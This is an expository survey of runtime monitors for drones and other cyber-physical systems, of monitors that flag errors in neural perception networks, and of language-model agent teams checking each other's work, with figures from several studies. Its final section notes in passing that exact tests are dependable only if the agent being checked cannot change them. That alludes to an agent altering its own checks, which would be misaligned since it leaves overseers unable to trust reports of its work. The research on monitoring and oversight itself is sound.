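Schirmer's doctoral thesis, *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (German Aerospace Center, DLR, 2026), places runtime verification between testing and formal proof. Testing takes little effort but covers only the scenarios that engineers choose. A proof covers every run of a mathematical model, but it takes a lot of effort, and the real machine may differ from the model. A monitor checks only the current run, but that run includes the actual wind and battery, and any combination of events that nobody thought to test.

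For the battery requirement, a tester might simulate 50 flights with warnings at different times. A proof would have to cover every possible time and everything else the planner might be doing. The monitor checks only the times of warnings and landings, so it also works with a planner whose code nobody outside the manufacturer has seen. But it can't detect a mistake until the mistake happens, possibly with a parcel on board.

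Engineers can also combine these methods. They can run a monitor on recorded flights and simulations to find mistakes before a machine goes into service, and use proof to check the monitor itself.

### Monitors that calculate with sensor data

LTL works with statements that are either true or false, but sensors produce numbers. Stream-based monitors therefore treat each sensor as a stream of values and calculate new streams from it. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues explain RTLola, a language for such monitors, with an example that has three parts:

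- Input: the height from an altimeter.
- Output: the average height over the last two minutes, recalculated every second.
- Trigger: a warning if the latest height differs from the average by more than 50.

This check can detect a sensor that suddenly jumps, but the limit has to suit the aircraft. If the drone hovered for two minutes and then climbed steadily at one metre per second, the average would fall further and further behind, and a limit of 50 metres would cause a false alarm after 71 seconds. The check could also miss the ice in the drone's altimeter, because that reading stops changing instead of jumping. Schirmer describes a different check that raises an alarm when a sensor gives exactly the same value six times in a row.

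NASA's Copilot works in a similar way and translates the monitor into the programming language C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. It turns the heating on when the average is below 18 °C and off when it is above 21 °C. If the average is 19.5 °C, one faulty reading of 38 °C can raise it to 23.2 °C and turn the heating off. Averaging more readings would reduce the effect of a single bad one but also delay the response to real changes.

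Copilot accepts only calculations that depend on a limited number of past values. The thermostat can therefore store five temperatures and overwrite the oldest with each new reading, so it never runs out of memory.

Translating a specification into C can introduce mistakes. Scott and colleagues built a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C program raises exactly the same alarms as the original specification. While testing it, they found several bugs in Copilot. In one, the function that gives the sign of a number returned 0 for zero in the specification but 1 in the C program. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors checked this way on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite signal. The proof assumes that the C compiler and the tool's model of both languages are correct, and it cannot show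 that the specification is what the engineers meant.

### Monitors on real aircraft

DLR used RTLola on superARTIS, an unmanned research helicopter. The monitors checked that the helicopter stayed inside a twelve-sided virtual fence, checked the quality of the satellite navigation data, and compared positions from that data with those calculated from an accelerometer. Baumeister and colleagues put the monitors on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. The monitors shared no memory or processor time with the control software and took their data from the helicopter's existing logger.

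The monitors added little overhead, each needing less than 600 bytes of memory and at most about 2.1 watts. When the team replayed data from an earlier flight, the fence monitor detected all twelve crossings. In another recording, people had pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed yard, where walls reflected the satellite signals. That recording produced 113 alarms about the satellite receiver and 36 about its disagreement with the accelerometer. The alarms were justified, but many had the same cause, so a pilot would have needed a summary. Schirmer reports that the fence monitor later flew on superARTIS.

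In another of Schirmer's flight tests, a drone had to visit ten waypoints in order. One monitor checked that the drone stayed within ten metres of the planned path. Another counted the seconds since the drone had last come within five metres of its next waypoint, and raised an alarm when the count passed 30. The drone stayed close to the path throughout the mission, so the path monitor alone would have missed that it reached one waypoint too late and never came within five metres of the last one.

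The German aircraft company Volocopter tested RTLola on the VoloDrone, which can carry 200 kilograms of cargo. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes several of the drone's requirements. For example, if the remote-control system loses contact with its main controller, it must switch to the secondary one within 200 milliseconds. The team ran the monitors on log files, in simulations, on the aircraft's hardware and finally in flight. The specifications stayed the same throughout, but the format of the incoming data kept changing, so the team put the code that handles the data in a separate layer.

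During the VoloDrone's flight test, the monitor reported to the remote pilot's ground station and did not control the aircraft. Tests like this show that monitors can detect violations with little overhead, but they don't show how many accidents monitors would prevent.

*A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes an equally unobtrusive version of R2U2, a monitoring system for unmanned aircraft. This version runs on an FPGA already on board, reads sensor values as they pass along the aircraft's shared data line, and sends nothing back.

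### Monitors that change what the worker does

Designers can also let a monitor change the worker's actions, which researchers call runtime enforcement. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) traces the idea to the computer scientist Fred Schneider, whose monitors stop a program just before it breaks a requirement. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. They cannot make a drone land, and stopping its software in mid-air would usually be worse than a late landing.

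Later monitors, called edit automata, can remove actions and insert new ones. On the drone, a monitor could intervene in four ways:

- Drop a command to release the parcel from too high up.
- Delay that command until the drone is two metres above the ground.
- Replace a command to leave the fenced area with a command to hover.
- Insert a landing command if nine seconds have passed since a low-battery warning.

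Researchers call such a monitor sound if the resulting behaviour always meets the requirement, and transparent if it doesn't change behaviour that is already acceptable. A monitor that replaced every command with "land" would be sound for the battery requirement but not transparent.

A monitor can enforce a requirement only through actions it controls. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) shows that a monitor cannot enforce a ban on an action that it cannot suppress. The drone's monitor can drop a command to cross the fence, but it cannot stop the wind from blowing the drone across. A monitor also cannot always delay an action. The drone can hold a parcel for another minute while it waits for the customer to confirm the address, but a steering command that arrives a minute late is useless.

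Enforcement also adds more overhead than observation. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) measured negligible overhead from monitors on a rover that inspects a site for radiation, and reports that earlier experiments found almost none as long as the monitors only detected failures. A monitor that enforces a requirement has to check each message before passing it on, so the worker has to wait.

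### When the requirement is wrong

In the example trace, the operator cancelled the drone's landing after three seconds, and the monitor raised no alarm because the requirement covers only the start of a landing. Engineers could also require the drone to continue landing until it touches down, but they would have to notice the gap first.

Schirmer looked for mistakes in ten specifications based on interviews with DLR engineers. The specifications had been tested on log files and simulations and were believed to be correct. Schirmer added assumptions about the inputs and assertions about what the monitor should calculate, and had a solver search for inputs that met the assumptions but broke an assertion. The search revealed six errors in four specifications, including a possible division by zero. In a fifth specification, two responses could become active at once.

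One of the monitors calculated how much fuel the aircraft had burned instead of how much was left. With 5 per cent of the fuel remaining, it would have reported the level as 95 per cent. The solver found the error because Schirmer had assumed that fuel only decreases and asserted that once the level falls below a threshold, it stays below it. The method works only if somebody thinks of the right assertion, and it sometimes rejects a correct specification.

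Assumptions can also be false in flight. Schirmer therefore generated monitors that check the assumptions continuously and evaluate the more complicated assertions only when an assumption fails. Compared with always checking everything, this reduced processing time by up to 64 per cent when every assumption held, but increased it by up to 34 per cent when they all failed.

Engineers can also make requirements easier to write by using a restricted form of English. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Munoz and colleagues, 2020) describes a NASA project, Monitoring ICAROUS, that did this. A tool called FRET translated the requirements into temporal logic, and Copilot turned the result into monitors that ran in flight.

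Language models can translate ordinary English into temporal logic, but they make mistakes that are easy to overlook. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that current models handled most of its test requirements well, especially those whose phrases correspond directly to logical operators. But for one requirement, several models often swapped the "if" and "then" parts. If a model did this to the battery requirement, the monitor would flag ordinary landings that no warning had preceded, and it would accept a drone that ignored every warning.

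Models can also misread the word "unless". *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which used 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, reports that models missed timing that was only implied and treated "unless" as a simple "if not". Suppose the drone must stay below 60 metres unless the operator gives clearance. This probably means that it may climb once it has clearance. Under the simpler reading, it could be above 60 metres only at the moment the clearance message arrived.

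Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that people must check any specification drafted by a language model, and that formal methods should still generate the monitor. One check is to run the monitor on a few traces whose correct verdicts are obvious. Traces of an ordinary landing and an ignored warning would expose the reversed battery requirement.

### When readings are noisy or missing

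According to *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), most stream-based tools treat sensor readings as exact, so they can give a definite verdict the data do not justify. If the drone's ceiling is 120 metres and its altimeter reads 119 but may be wrong by up to two metres, the true height could be from 117 to 121 metres, so the monitor should treat this as a possible violation.

Storing each value as a range is safe but often too pessimistic. Suppose the altimeter reads 60 metres and then 62, and is wrong by the same unknown amount each time, up to two metres. As ranges, the heights are 58 to 62 and 60 to 64, so the drone could have done anything from descending two metres to climbing six. The monitor can get a better answer by storing the heights as 60 + 2e and 62 + 2e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Subtracting the first from the second cancels the shared error and leaves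 a climb of exactly two metres.

Sets of values described this way are called zonotopes. Real readings also contain a random error that differs each time, so each reading adds another unknown. At ten readings a second, a twenty-minute flight would produce 12,000 unknowns. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) keeps memory use fixed by merging unknowns in a way that may overstate the uncertainty but never understates it. The monitor does not miss a violation as long as the real errors stay within the assumed limits, but merging can cause false alarms. The team compared several ways of merging and found that the best one made monitoring more precise and faster than existing methods.

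If the drone loses the messages from seconds 5 to 12 after a warning, the monitor may be unable to determine whether a landing began in time. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for such cases. One of them means that the answer is unknown but the monitor will never observe a violation, so an operator would know that waiting for an alarm is pointless.

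Some faults leave no sign in the data. While the drone hovers, for example, its readings may look the same with or without ice in the altimeter. Bollig explains that a monitor is guaranteed to detect a hidden fault only if every run with the fault eventually looks different from every run without it. Even then, there may be no limit on how long the difference takes to appear.

The parts' clocks can also differ. If the flight controller's clock is two seconds ahead of the planner's, a landing nine seconds after a warning will appear to come eleven seconds after it. Runtime Verification 2026's *Program* (2026) includes a paper on monitoring machines whose parts do not share a clock.

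### When the alarm comes too late

The battery monitor outputs "false" only after the drone has missed its deadline. A simple remedy is to set an earlier warning deadline, such as seven seconds. The monitor can also output "false" earlier if it uses facts about the drone. For example, if the drone needs at least three seconds to prepare for landing and has not started by second 8, the monitor can output "false" then, because the drone will be late.

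A monitor can also predict where the machine is going. Scott and colleagues describe a Copilot monitor that checks whether a drone is keeping well clear of another aircraft. If s is the other aircraft's horizontal position relative to the drone and v its relative velocity, the time until they are closest is

t = −(s · v) / (v · v)

Suppose the other aircraft is 600 metres ahead and 50 metres to one side, and the gap ahead is closing at 40 metres per second. In 15 seconds they will be at their closest, 50 metres apart. If the limits were 100 metres and 20 seconds, the monitor would already detect a horizontal violation. It would raise an alarm only if the aircraft were also too close in height or soon would be. The calculation assumes that both aircraft fly straight on, so it can cause a false alarm if one is about to turn away and miss a danger if one is about to turn towards the other.

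Ferrando suggests that language models could help by predicting what is likely to happen next. For example, a model trained on driving records might predict that a car will brake when a pedestrian approaches a crossing. If the prediction is unreliable, the monitor would ignore it and use only what it has observed. This is still a proposal, and Ferrando warns that language models may be too slow for machines that have to react quickly.

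Even a prompt alarm may leave too little room for the response. Schirmer simulated three cargo aircraft that ended their flight as soon as a monitor detected that they had crossed a boundary. Two came down by parachute and always stayed within their 400-metre safety buffer. The third, a gyrocopter, cut its engine and descended slowly on its freely turning rotor. In a strong tailwind, it sometimes drifted beyond its 1,200-metre buffer. Schirmer concluded that the gyrocopter needs either a larger buffer or a ban on flying in such winds.

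## Can a monitor tell when a learned perception system is wrong?

Suppose the drone must not lower a parcel while a person is within five metres of the drop point. Engineers can write this rule in temporal logic and generate a monitor from it, but the monitor relies on a neural network to detect people in camera images. Nobody can write a formal definition of a person in terms of pixels. If such a definition existed, programmers could use it in place of the network.

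Simpler sensors do not remove the difficulty. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car's emergency brake. A laser can detect an object ahead, but it cannot tell a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which the car may only need to slow down slightly. A car that stopped for every object would be of little use. Monitors therefore look for indirect signs that the network is probably wrong. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) groups monitors by whether they check the network's input, its internal activity or its output.

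### Input, internal activity and output

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple input monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It calculates four numbers for each image: brightness, colour saturation, amount of edge detail, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixels are. The team fitted a curve to the distribution of each number across the training images and set limits that exclude the extremes, such as the outermost 1 per cent. The monitor rejects an image if any of its four numbers falls outside these limits.

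This kind of check can detect glare or a noisy camera, but an unknown object in normal light would probably pass. Some input monitors therefore use an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the training images. The score is the difference between an image and its reconstruction, which tends to be large for unusual images. Ferreira and colleagues warn that the autoencoder may learn different features from the network it monitors, so the two may have trouble with different images.

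A monitor of internal activity uses the numbers that the network's units produce as they process an image. The box monitor, for example, records the lowest and highest value of each unit in a late layer over the training images. If one unit ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and another from 1.1 to 3.0, the monitor rejects an image that produces 0.5 and 3.4, because 3.4 is above the second unit's range. Training images often form clusters, so designers can draw a separate box around each cluster and have the monitor reject images that fall between the boxes. One odd training image can stretch a box, because the most extreme values set its limits. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, left out the training images that the network had got wrong, which raised the average share of errors detected from 75 to 77 per cent. An earlier monitor by Cheng,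 Nührenberg and Yasuoka, in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, stores patterns of activity from training and measures how much a new pattern differs from them.

The most common output monitor uses the network's own confidence. A classifier gives each possible answer a raw score z, and the softmax formula turns these scores into shares that add up to one:

share of answer i = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(z) over all answers)

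If "person", "bush" and "lawn" score 4, 2 and 1, the share for "person" is 84 per cent. Designers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95 per cent of the correct answers in a set of test images. If that threshold is 80 per cent, the monitor accepts "person".

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 1, −1 and −2 also give "person" 84 per cent, although the evidence for every answer is weaker. The decision demon in Selfridge's Pandemonium had the same weakness. An alternative, the energy score, uses the logarithm of the sum in the formula. It is 4.2 for the first set of scores and 1.2 for the second, so a threshold between those values would separate the two sets.

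### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Many of these monitors detect images that differ from the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. Designers usually want to detect wrong answers instead. Guérin and colleagues show the difference with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They brightened the photographs so much that accuracy fell from 94 to 38 per cent, but the network still recognised a cat in one of them. It also labelled an unaltered photograph of a frog as a ship. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would reject the correct answer about the cat and accept the wrong one about the frog.

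Guérin and colleagues then calculated how many errors such a perfect detector would catch. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object the network had never learned, the detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most tests, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to cause errors.

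In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that common methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs wrongly treat uncertainty, or an unusual pattern of internal activity, as unfamiliarity, and that larger models and more data do not fix this. For example, a network may be uncertain about a photograph that could show either a cat or a small dog, even if both animals were common in its training data.

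Detecting unfamiliar images can still be useful where such images cause many of the errors. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025), stricter filtering of unfamiliar street scenes notably improved the results of networks that label each part of an image. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check, which would discard a network's answer if the internal features the network normally relies on were missing, even if the image looked normal and the answer was confident.

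### Detection rates in recent tests

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. They counted an answer as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or placed it too inaccurately. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images. Besides the monitors of image statistics and internal activity, the team used a third that checked whether the aircraft's position and tilt were within the range for a normal landing. Their results give these rates:

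| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Good answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and tilt | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal activity (boxes) | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors catch almost half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues emphasise on this basis that they complement each other. But the monitors also reject 41 per cent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would catch 41 per cent of the errors. The image-statistics monitor did hardly better than chance. The box monitor caught the most errors relative to the number of images it rejected. Dario and colleagues judge that the monitors reject too many good answers for use in safety-critical systems.

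In tests on road scenes, a detector's internal activity also seems more informative than its confidence. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, compared monitors on two sets of driving images, KITTI and BDD100K, with two object detectors on each. Their own monitor, which combines several layers of the detector, ranked images with missed objects above images without them 72 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 85 per cent for a monitor based on confidence. At the chosen thresholds, it failed to flag 3 to 21 per cent of the images with missed objects, compared with 17 to 42 per cent for the confidence monitor. They do not give false-alarm rates, so some of the low figures could come from monitors that raise alarms very often.

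Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, do report false alarms. They monitored a lidar-based detector on 6,019 frames from the nuScenes driving data, looking for missed road users in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead of the car. The detector missed at least one in 15 per cent of frames. When set to catch 95 per cent of those frames, their best monitor also flagged 76 per cent of the others, so only about 18 per cent of its alarms would be real. When set to catch half, it flagged 24 per cent of the others. The detector's confidence predicted misses worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain more missed objects but also more objects that are easy to detect.

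### Thresholds in new conditions

A threshold that suits one set of conditions may not suit another. When Dario and colleagues added light random noise to the runway images, the network was wrong on 32 per cent of them, but the image-statistics monitor rejected practically all the images. With moderate frosted blur, the same monitor rejected 16 per cent of the wrong answers and 22 per cent of the good ones, which is worse than rejecting images at random.

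The box monitor failed in a different way. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images, and the monitor caught only 6 per cent of those errors. One likely reason is that the monitor checks the internal activity behind each runway the network reports, so it has nothing to check when the network reports none.

A small change in threshold can also greatly change how many faults a monitor detects. *Vmem-φ* (2026) tests a monitor for spiking neural networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, the monitor flagged 2.8 per cent of normal data and detected every severe case of dropout, a fault in which input data go missing. At the 99th percentile, it flagged 0.5 per cent of normal data but detected less than 1 per cent of dropouts.

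Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested 24 image monitors against nine threats, including new kinds of object, blur and deliberate attacks. Thresholds worked best when the team chose them using examples of the same threat. Without those examples, using ordinary images alone usually worked better than adding a mixture of other threats. This makes many published results too optimistic, because a monitor's main purpose is to protect against problems its designers did not foresee.

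Statistical guarantees have the same limitation. Suppose a robot completes n tasks successfully, and its designers set the alarm threshold at the highest score from those runs. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, the chance that its score exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm is at most 1/(n + 1). Nine runs therefore guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 10 per cent, and five runs guarantee at most 17 per cent. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a guarantee of this kind for robots controlled by AI models, and notes that it does not apply once conditions change.

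A monitor can help limit false alarms by adjusting its threshold as it works, but not under all conditions. In simulated robot tasks, the adaptive monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) kept its false-alarm rate between 8 and 9 per cent in most tests, while a fixed-threshold method's rate ranged from 8 to 23 per cent. When several conditions changed together, the adaptive monitor's rate rose to between 19 and 37 per cent. The monitor also had to update its threshold only after successful runs. When it updated after failures too, the share of failures it detected in one test fell from 94 to 29 per cent.

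### Why most alarms are false when errors are rare

The runway network was wrong on one image in five. A network that is good enough for a delivery drone should be wrong far less often, which makes the monitor's job harder. Suppose the drone's network dangerously misreads one frame in 10,000. Its monitor catches 95 per cent of these frames and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others, which is much better than the lidar monitor in the nuScenes test. In a million frames, the results would be:

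| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 misread frames | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 good frames | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in 106. At ten frames per second, a twenty-minute flight has 12,000 frames, so the monitor would raise about 120 false alarms, or about one every ten seconds. If every alarm switched control to a fallback that hovers or lands, the drone could hardly complete a delivery.

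Catching more errors barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if a monitor caught all 100 misread frames, only one alarm in 101 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. The calculation also depends on what counts as dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues note that mistaking a tree for a street lamp might not change what a vehicle does, so a monitor that flags every wrong answer would raise many alarms about harmless mistakes.

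### Agreement over time

The drone can reduce false alarms by waiting until the monitor has flagged several frames in a row. If false alarms in successive frames were independent, three in a row would occur with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, and the drone would have a false alarm about once in 80 flights. The monitor would still catch 86 per cent of misreadings that last three frames, if detections in successive frames were also independent.

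Frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so if a shadow causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably cause another in the next. If the chance of a false alarm in any one frame is 1 per cent and the chance of a repeat is 90 per cent, the probability of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81 per cent. Waiting for three alarms in a row therefore removes only about a fifth of the false alarms. Missed faults persist for the same reason. If the monitor accepts a frame in which the network has missed a crouching child, it will probably accept the next one too.

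The measured gains from using several frames are also small. When Yatbaz and colleagues tested a version of the monitor with different numbers of frames, its false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection fell from 83 per cent with one frame to 77 per cent with eight frames covering 3.5 seconds. They suggest persistent errors may also explain part of the monitor's apparent ability to predict misses about a second ahead.

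Combining frames works better for detecting a lasting change in conditions, such as a dirty lens. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that detection generally improved as the monitor compared larger groups of images with the training data. However, larger groups take longer to collect. The monitor in *Vmem-φ* averages 64 frames over 3.2 seconds. At its top speed of 12 metres per second, the drone would fly 38 metres in that time, more than the 30 metres it needs to stop before a wall.

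A monitor can also check whether the perception system's outputs are consistent over time. Ferreira and colleagues describe one that raises an alarm when an object keeps appearing and disappearing between video frames. Such a monitor can catch a detector that finds a pedestrian only in some frames, but not one that never finds the pedestrian.

### Comparing camera and lidar

A different sensor can supply evidence missing from the camera image. If lidar detects a solid object where the camera network reports an empty lawn, at least one of them is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that compares the shapes in a labelled camera image with lidar measurements, and another that looks for missed objects by comparing the detector's results from two cameras. A second camera of the same type is cheaper, but darkness or glare is likely to affect both cameras.

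Suppose the drone raises an alarm only when both its camera monitor and a lidar check detect a problem. Suppose also that each catches 95 per cent of dangerous misreadings and flags 1 per cent of good frames, and that their errors are independent. Together they catch 90 per cent of dangerous misreadings and flag one good frame in 10,000. About 47 per cent of the alarms are then real, compared with 1 per cent for the camera monitor alone.

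Camera and lidar can also make mistakes at the same time, as separately written programs do. Heavy rain, for example, can blur the image and scatter the laser pulses. If the lidar check also flags 20 per cent of the good frames that the camera monitor wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real falls from 47 to about 4 per cent. If both must agree, the drone also does not respond to a correct warning from only one of them. Responding to either warning would catch more misreadings but produce nearly twice as many false alarms as the camera monitor alone.

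Lidar can check only some of the camera network's output. Ferreira and colleagues explain that comparisons with simple sensors work for tasks involving shape or position, but not for tasks that depend purely on meaning. For example, lidar may confirm that something about as tall as a person is standing in the garden, but it may not show whether it is a person or a statue.

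## Do language-model agents become more reliable by checking one another?

A lidar sensor can check a camera network's report of an empty lawn by detecting whether something solid is there. Language-model agents mostly produce plans, programs and arguments, and no sensor can measure whether an argument is sound, so designers often have another language-model agent check the work. In controlled comparisons, these checks remove some mistakes, but a team of agents seldom does better overall than one agent with the same amount of computing. Fixed rules and exact tests are more dependable where they are available, provided the agent being checked cannot change them.

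### How a team works

Suppose a company asks a team of language-model agents to write the routine that lands its delivery drone when the battery runs low. The team might divide the work like this:

- The planner breaks the job into steps, such as estimating the energy a landing needs, choosing a place to land and writing the code.
- Workers each carry out one step.
- The critic reads their results and writes objections, and the workers revise.
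- The verifier decides whether the finished routine is acceptable, perhaps after running some tests.

The agents are often copies of one language model with different instructions. They send each other task descriptions, code, test results and objections as text. Each agent has only the information about the others' work that these messages contain. Suppose the drone measures height from the depot. If the planner has this information but omits it from the task description, the worker may write code for height above sea level. A critic that receives the same incomplete description has no basis for objecting.

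Teams of agents can use any of the three monitoring arrangements. Several agents can answer separately while a simple program counts their votes. A lead agent, or orchestrator, can hand out the work and check the results, which is one-way monitoring. In a debate, the agents read and criticise each other's answers, which is mutual monitoring. Designers also mix these arrangements. One of the designs tested in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) sends a question to two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic that looks for pitfalls. A fifth agent then writes the final answer from their reports.

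### How teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 runs of seven frameworks, which are software packages for building such teams. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

- Faults in the system's design, such as an agent that disobeys the task specification.
- Poor coordination, such as an agent that ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification.
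- Poor verification, when nobody checks the result or the check is inadequate.

A verifier was often not enough, because many verifiers made only shallow checks. A shallow verifier for the landing routine might confirm that the code runs but not that the drone lands before its battery is empty. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall goal, task success improved by 15.6 per cent.

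Some failures are much simpler. *MASLab* (2025) analysed errors in AgentVerse, a framework that first prompts a language model to list a set number of team members in a fixed format. With a fairly small model, badly formatted responses accounted for 22 to 57 per cent of errors, depending on the set of questions. A few lines of ordinary code could detect such a response and request another.

Other failures come from the checking itself. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which teams of agents estimated probabilities. In one, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, the later stages of a chain gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence. In the third, agents interpreted the same question differently and settled near the midpoint of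 their estimates, which is the kind of outcome Minsky's principle of non-compromise was meant to prevent.

Cemri and colleagues studied teams whose members share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends their classification to agents that work for different people and hold private information. Suppose the drone company's agent asks a shopping centre's agent for permission to land on its roof. The centre's agent may withhold how busy the roof is because its owner told it to, which is a failure for the drone company but correct behaviour for the centre. It is harder for these agents to monitor each other because neither can inspect the other's information and they have different standards for acceptable behaviour.

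### One agent against a team

A list of failures cannot show whether a single agent would have failed less often. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. They used nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations. Single agents and teams had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget. The average success rates on five of the six sets were:

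| Task | Single agent | Separate workers | Lead agent checks workers | Agents debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

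The system joined the separate workers' results without a vote, so nothing caught a worker's mistake. On all five sets of tasks, teams that checked their work did better than teams that did not, but a single agent usually did about as well as the teams that checked, or better. Averaged over the five sets, the single agent succeeded on 47.7 per cent of tasks, teams with a lead agent on 47.2 per cent and debating teams on 48.9 per cent.

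On the sixth set, which consists of command-line tasks, checking did not help. The single agent succeeded on 34.4 per cent, separate workers on 35.0 per cent and teams with a lead agent on 27.8 per cent. These figures and those for fixing software are less certain, because each combination attempted only 20 tasks.

The large differences between tasks come mainly from whether the work divides naturally. In financial analysis, one agent can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. The lead agent combines their findings. Building a wall in Minecraft takes a single agent three steps: look up the recipe, put the stones in the grid and craft the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents. Only the crafting agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up the budget.

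Checking reduced particular kinds of mistake. The rate of errors from leaving out relevant context was 24.1 per cent among separate workers, 11.2 per cent in debates and 8.3 per cent with a lead agent. For logical contradictions, the corresponding rates were 16.8, 11.5 and 9.1 per cent. However, communication also introduced mistakes, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what. The rate of these was 1.8 per cent with a lead agent, 3.2 per cent in debates and 12.4 per cent in teams that combined a lead agent with direct exchanges between workers.

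Checking also takes time from the work. A single agent needed about seven turns per task, while debating teams needed 26, teams with a lead agent 28, and the combined design 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the average number of turns in a team of n agents:

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six, so doubling the team nearly triples the number of turns. With a fixed budget, each agent in a large team can do little reasoning of its own.

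Kim and colleagues also report that separate workers amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with a lead agent 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from the run records, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not of how often the teams fail. The share of tasks that fail rises by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

As a rough rule, teams stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. A better agent leaves fewer mistakes to correct, but communication still takes as many resources. The rule has exceptions, such as debate between agents on office tasks, and rests on only six sets of tasks. The strongest models in the comparison were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models exceed 45 per cent on more tasks, so if the rule still holds, fewer tasks will benefit from a team.

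In teams where a lead agent reviewed the workers' output, strong workers mattered more than a strong leader. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on the web task and found that, for all three companies' models, teams with strong workers and a weak leader did better than teams with weak workers and a strong leader.

### Equal amounts of thinking

Tran and Kiela matched budgets more strictly. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many models write out some reasoning before they answer. Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on reasoning tokens. The questions required several linked facts, such as the birthplace of the founder of the company that made a certain film. Average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions was:

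| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Workers in sequence | Debate | Several answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

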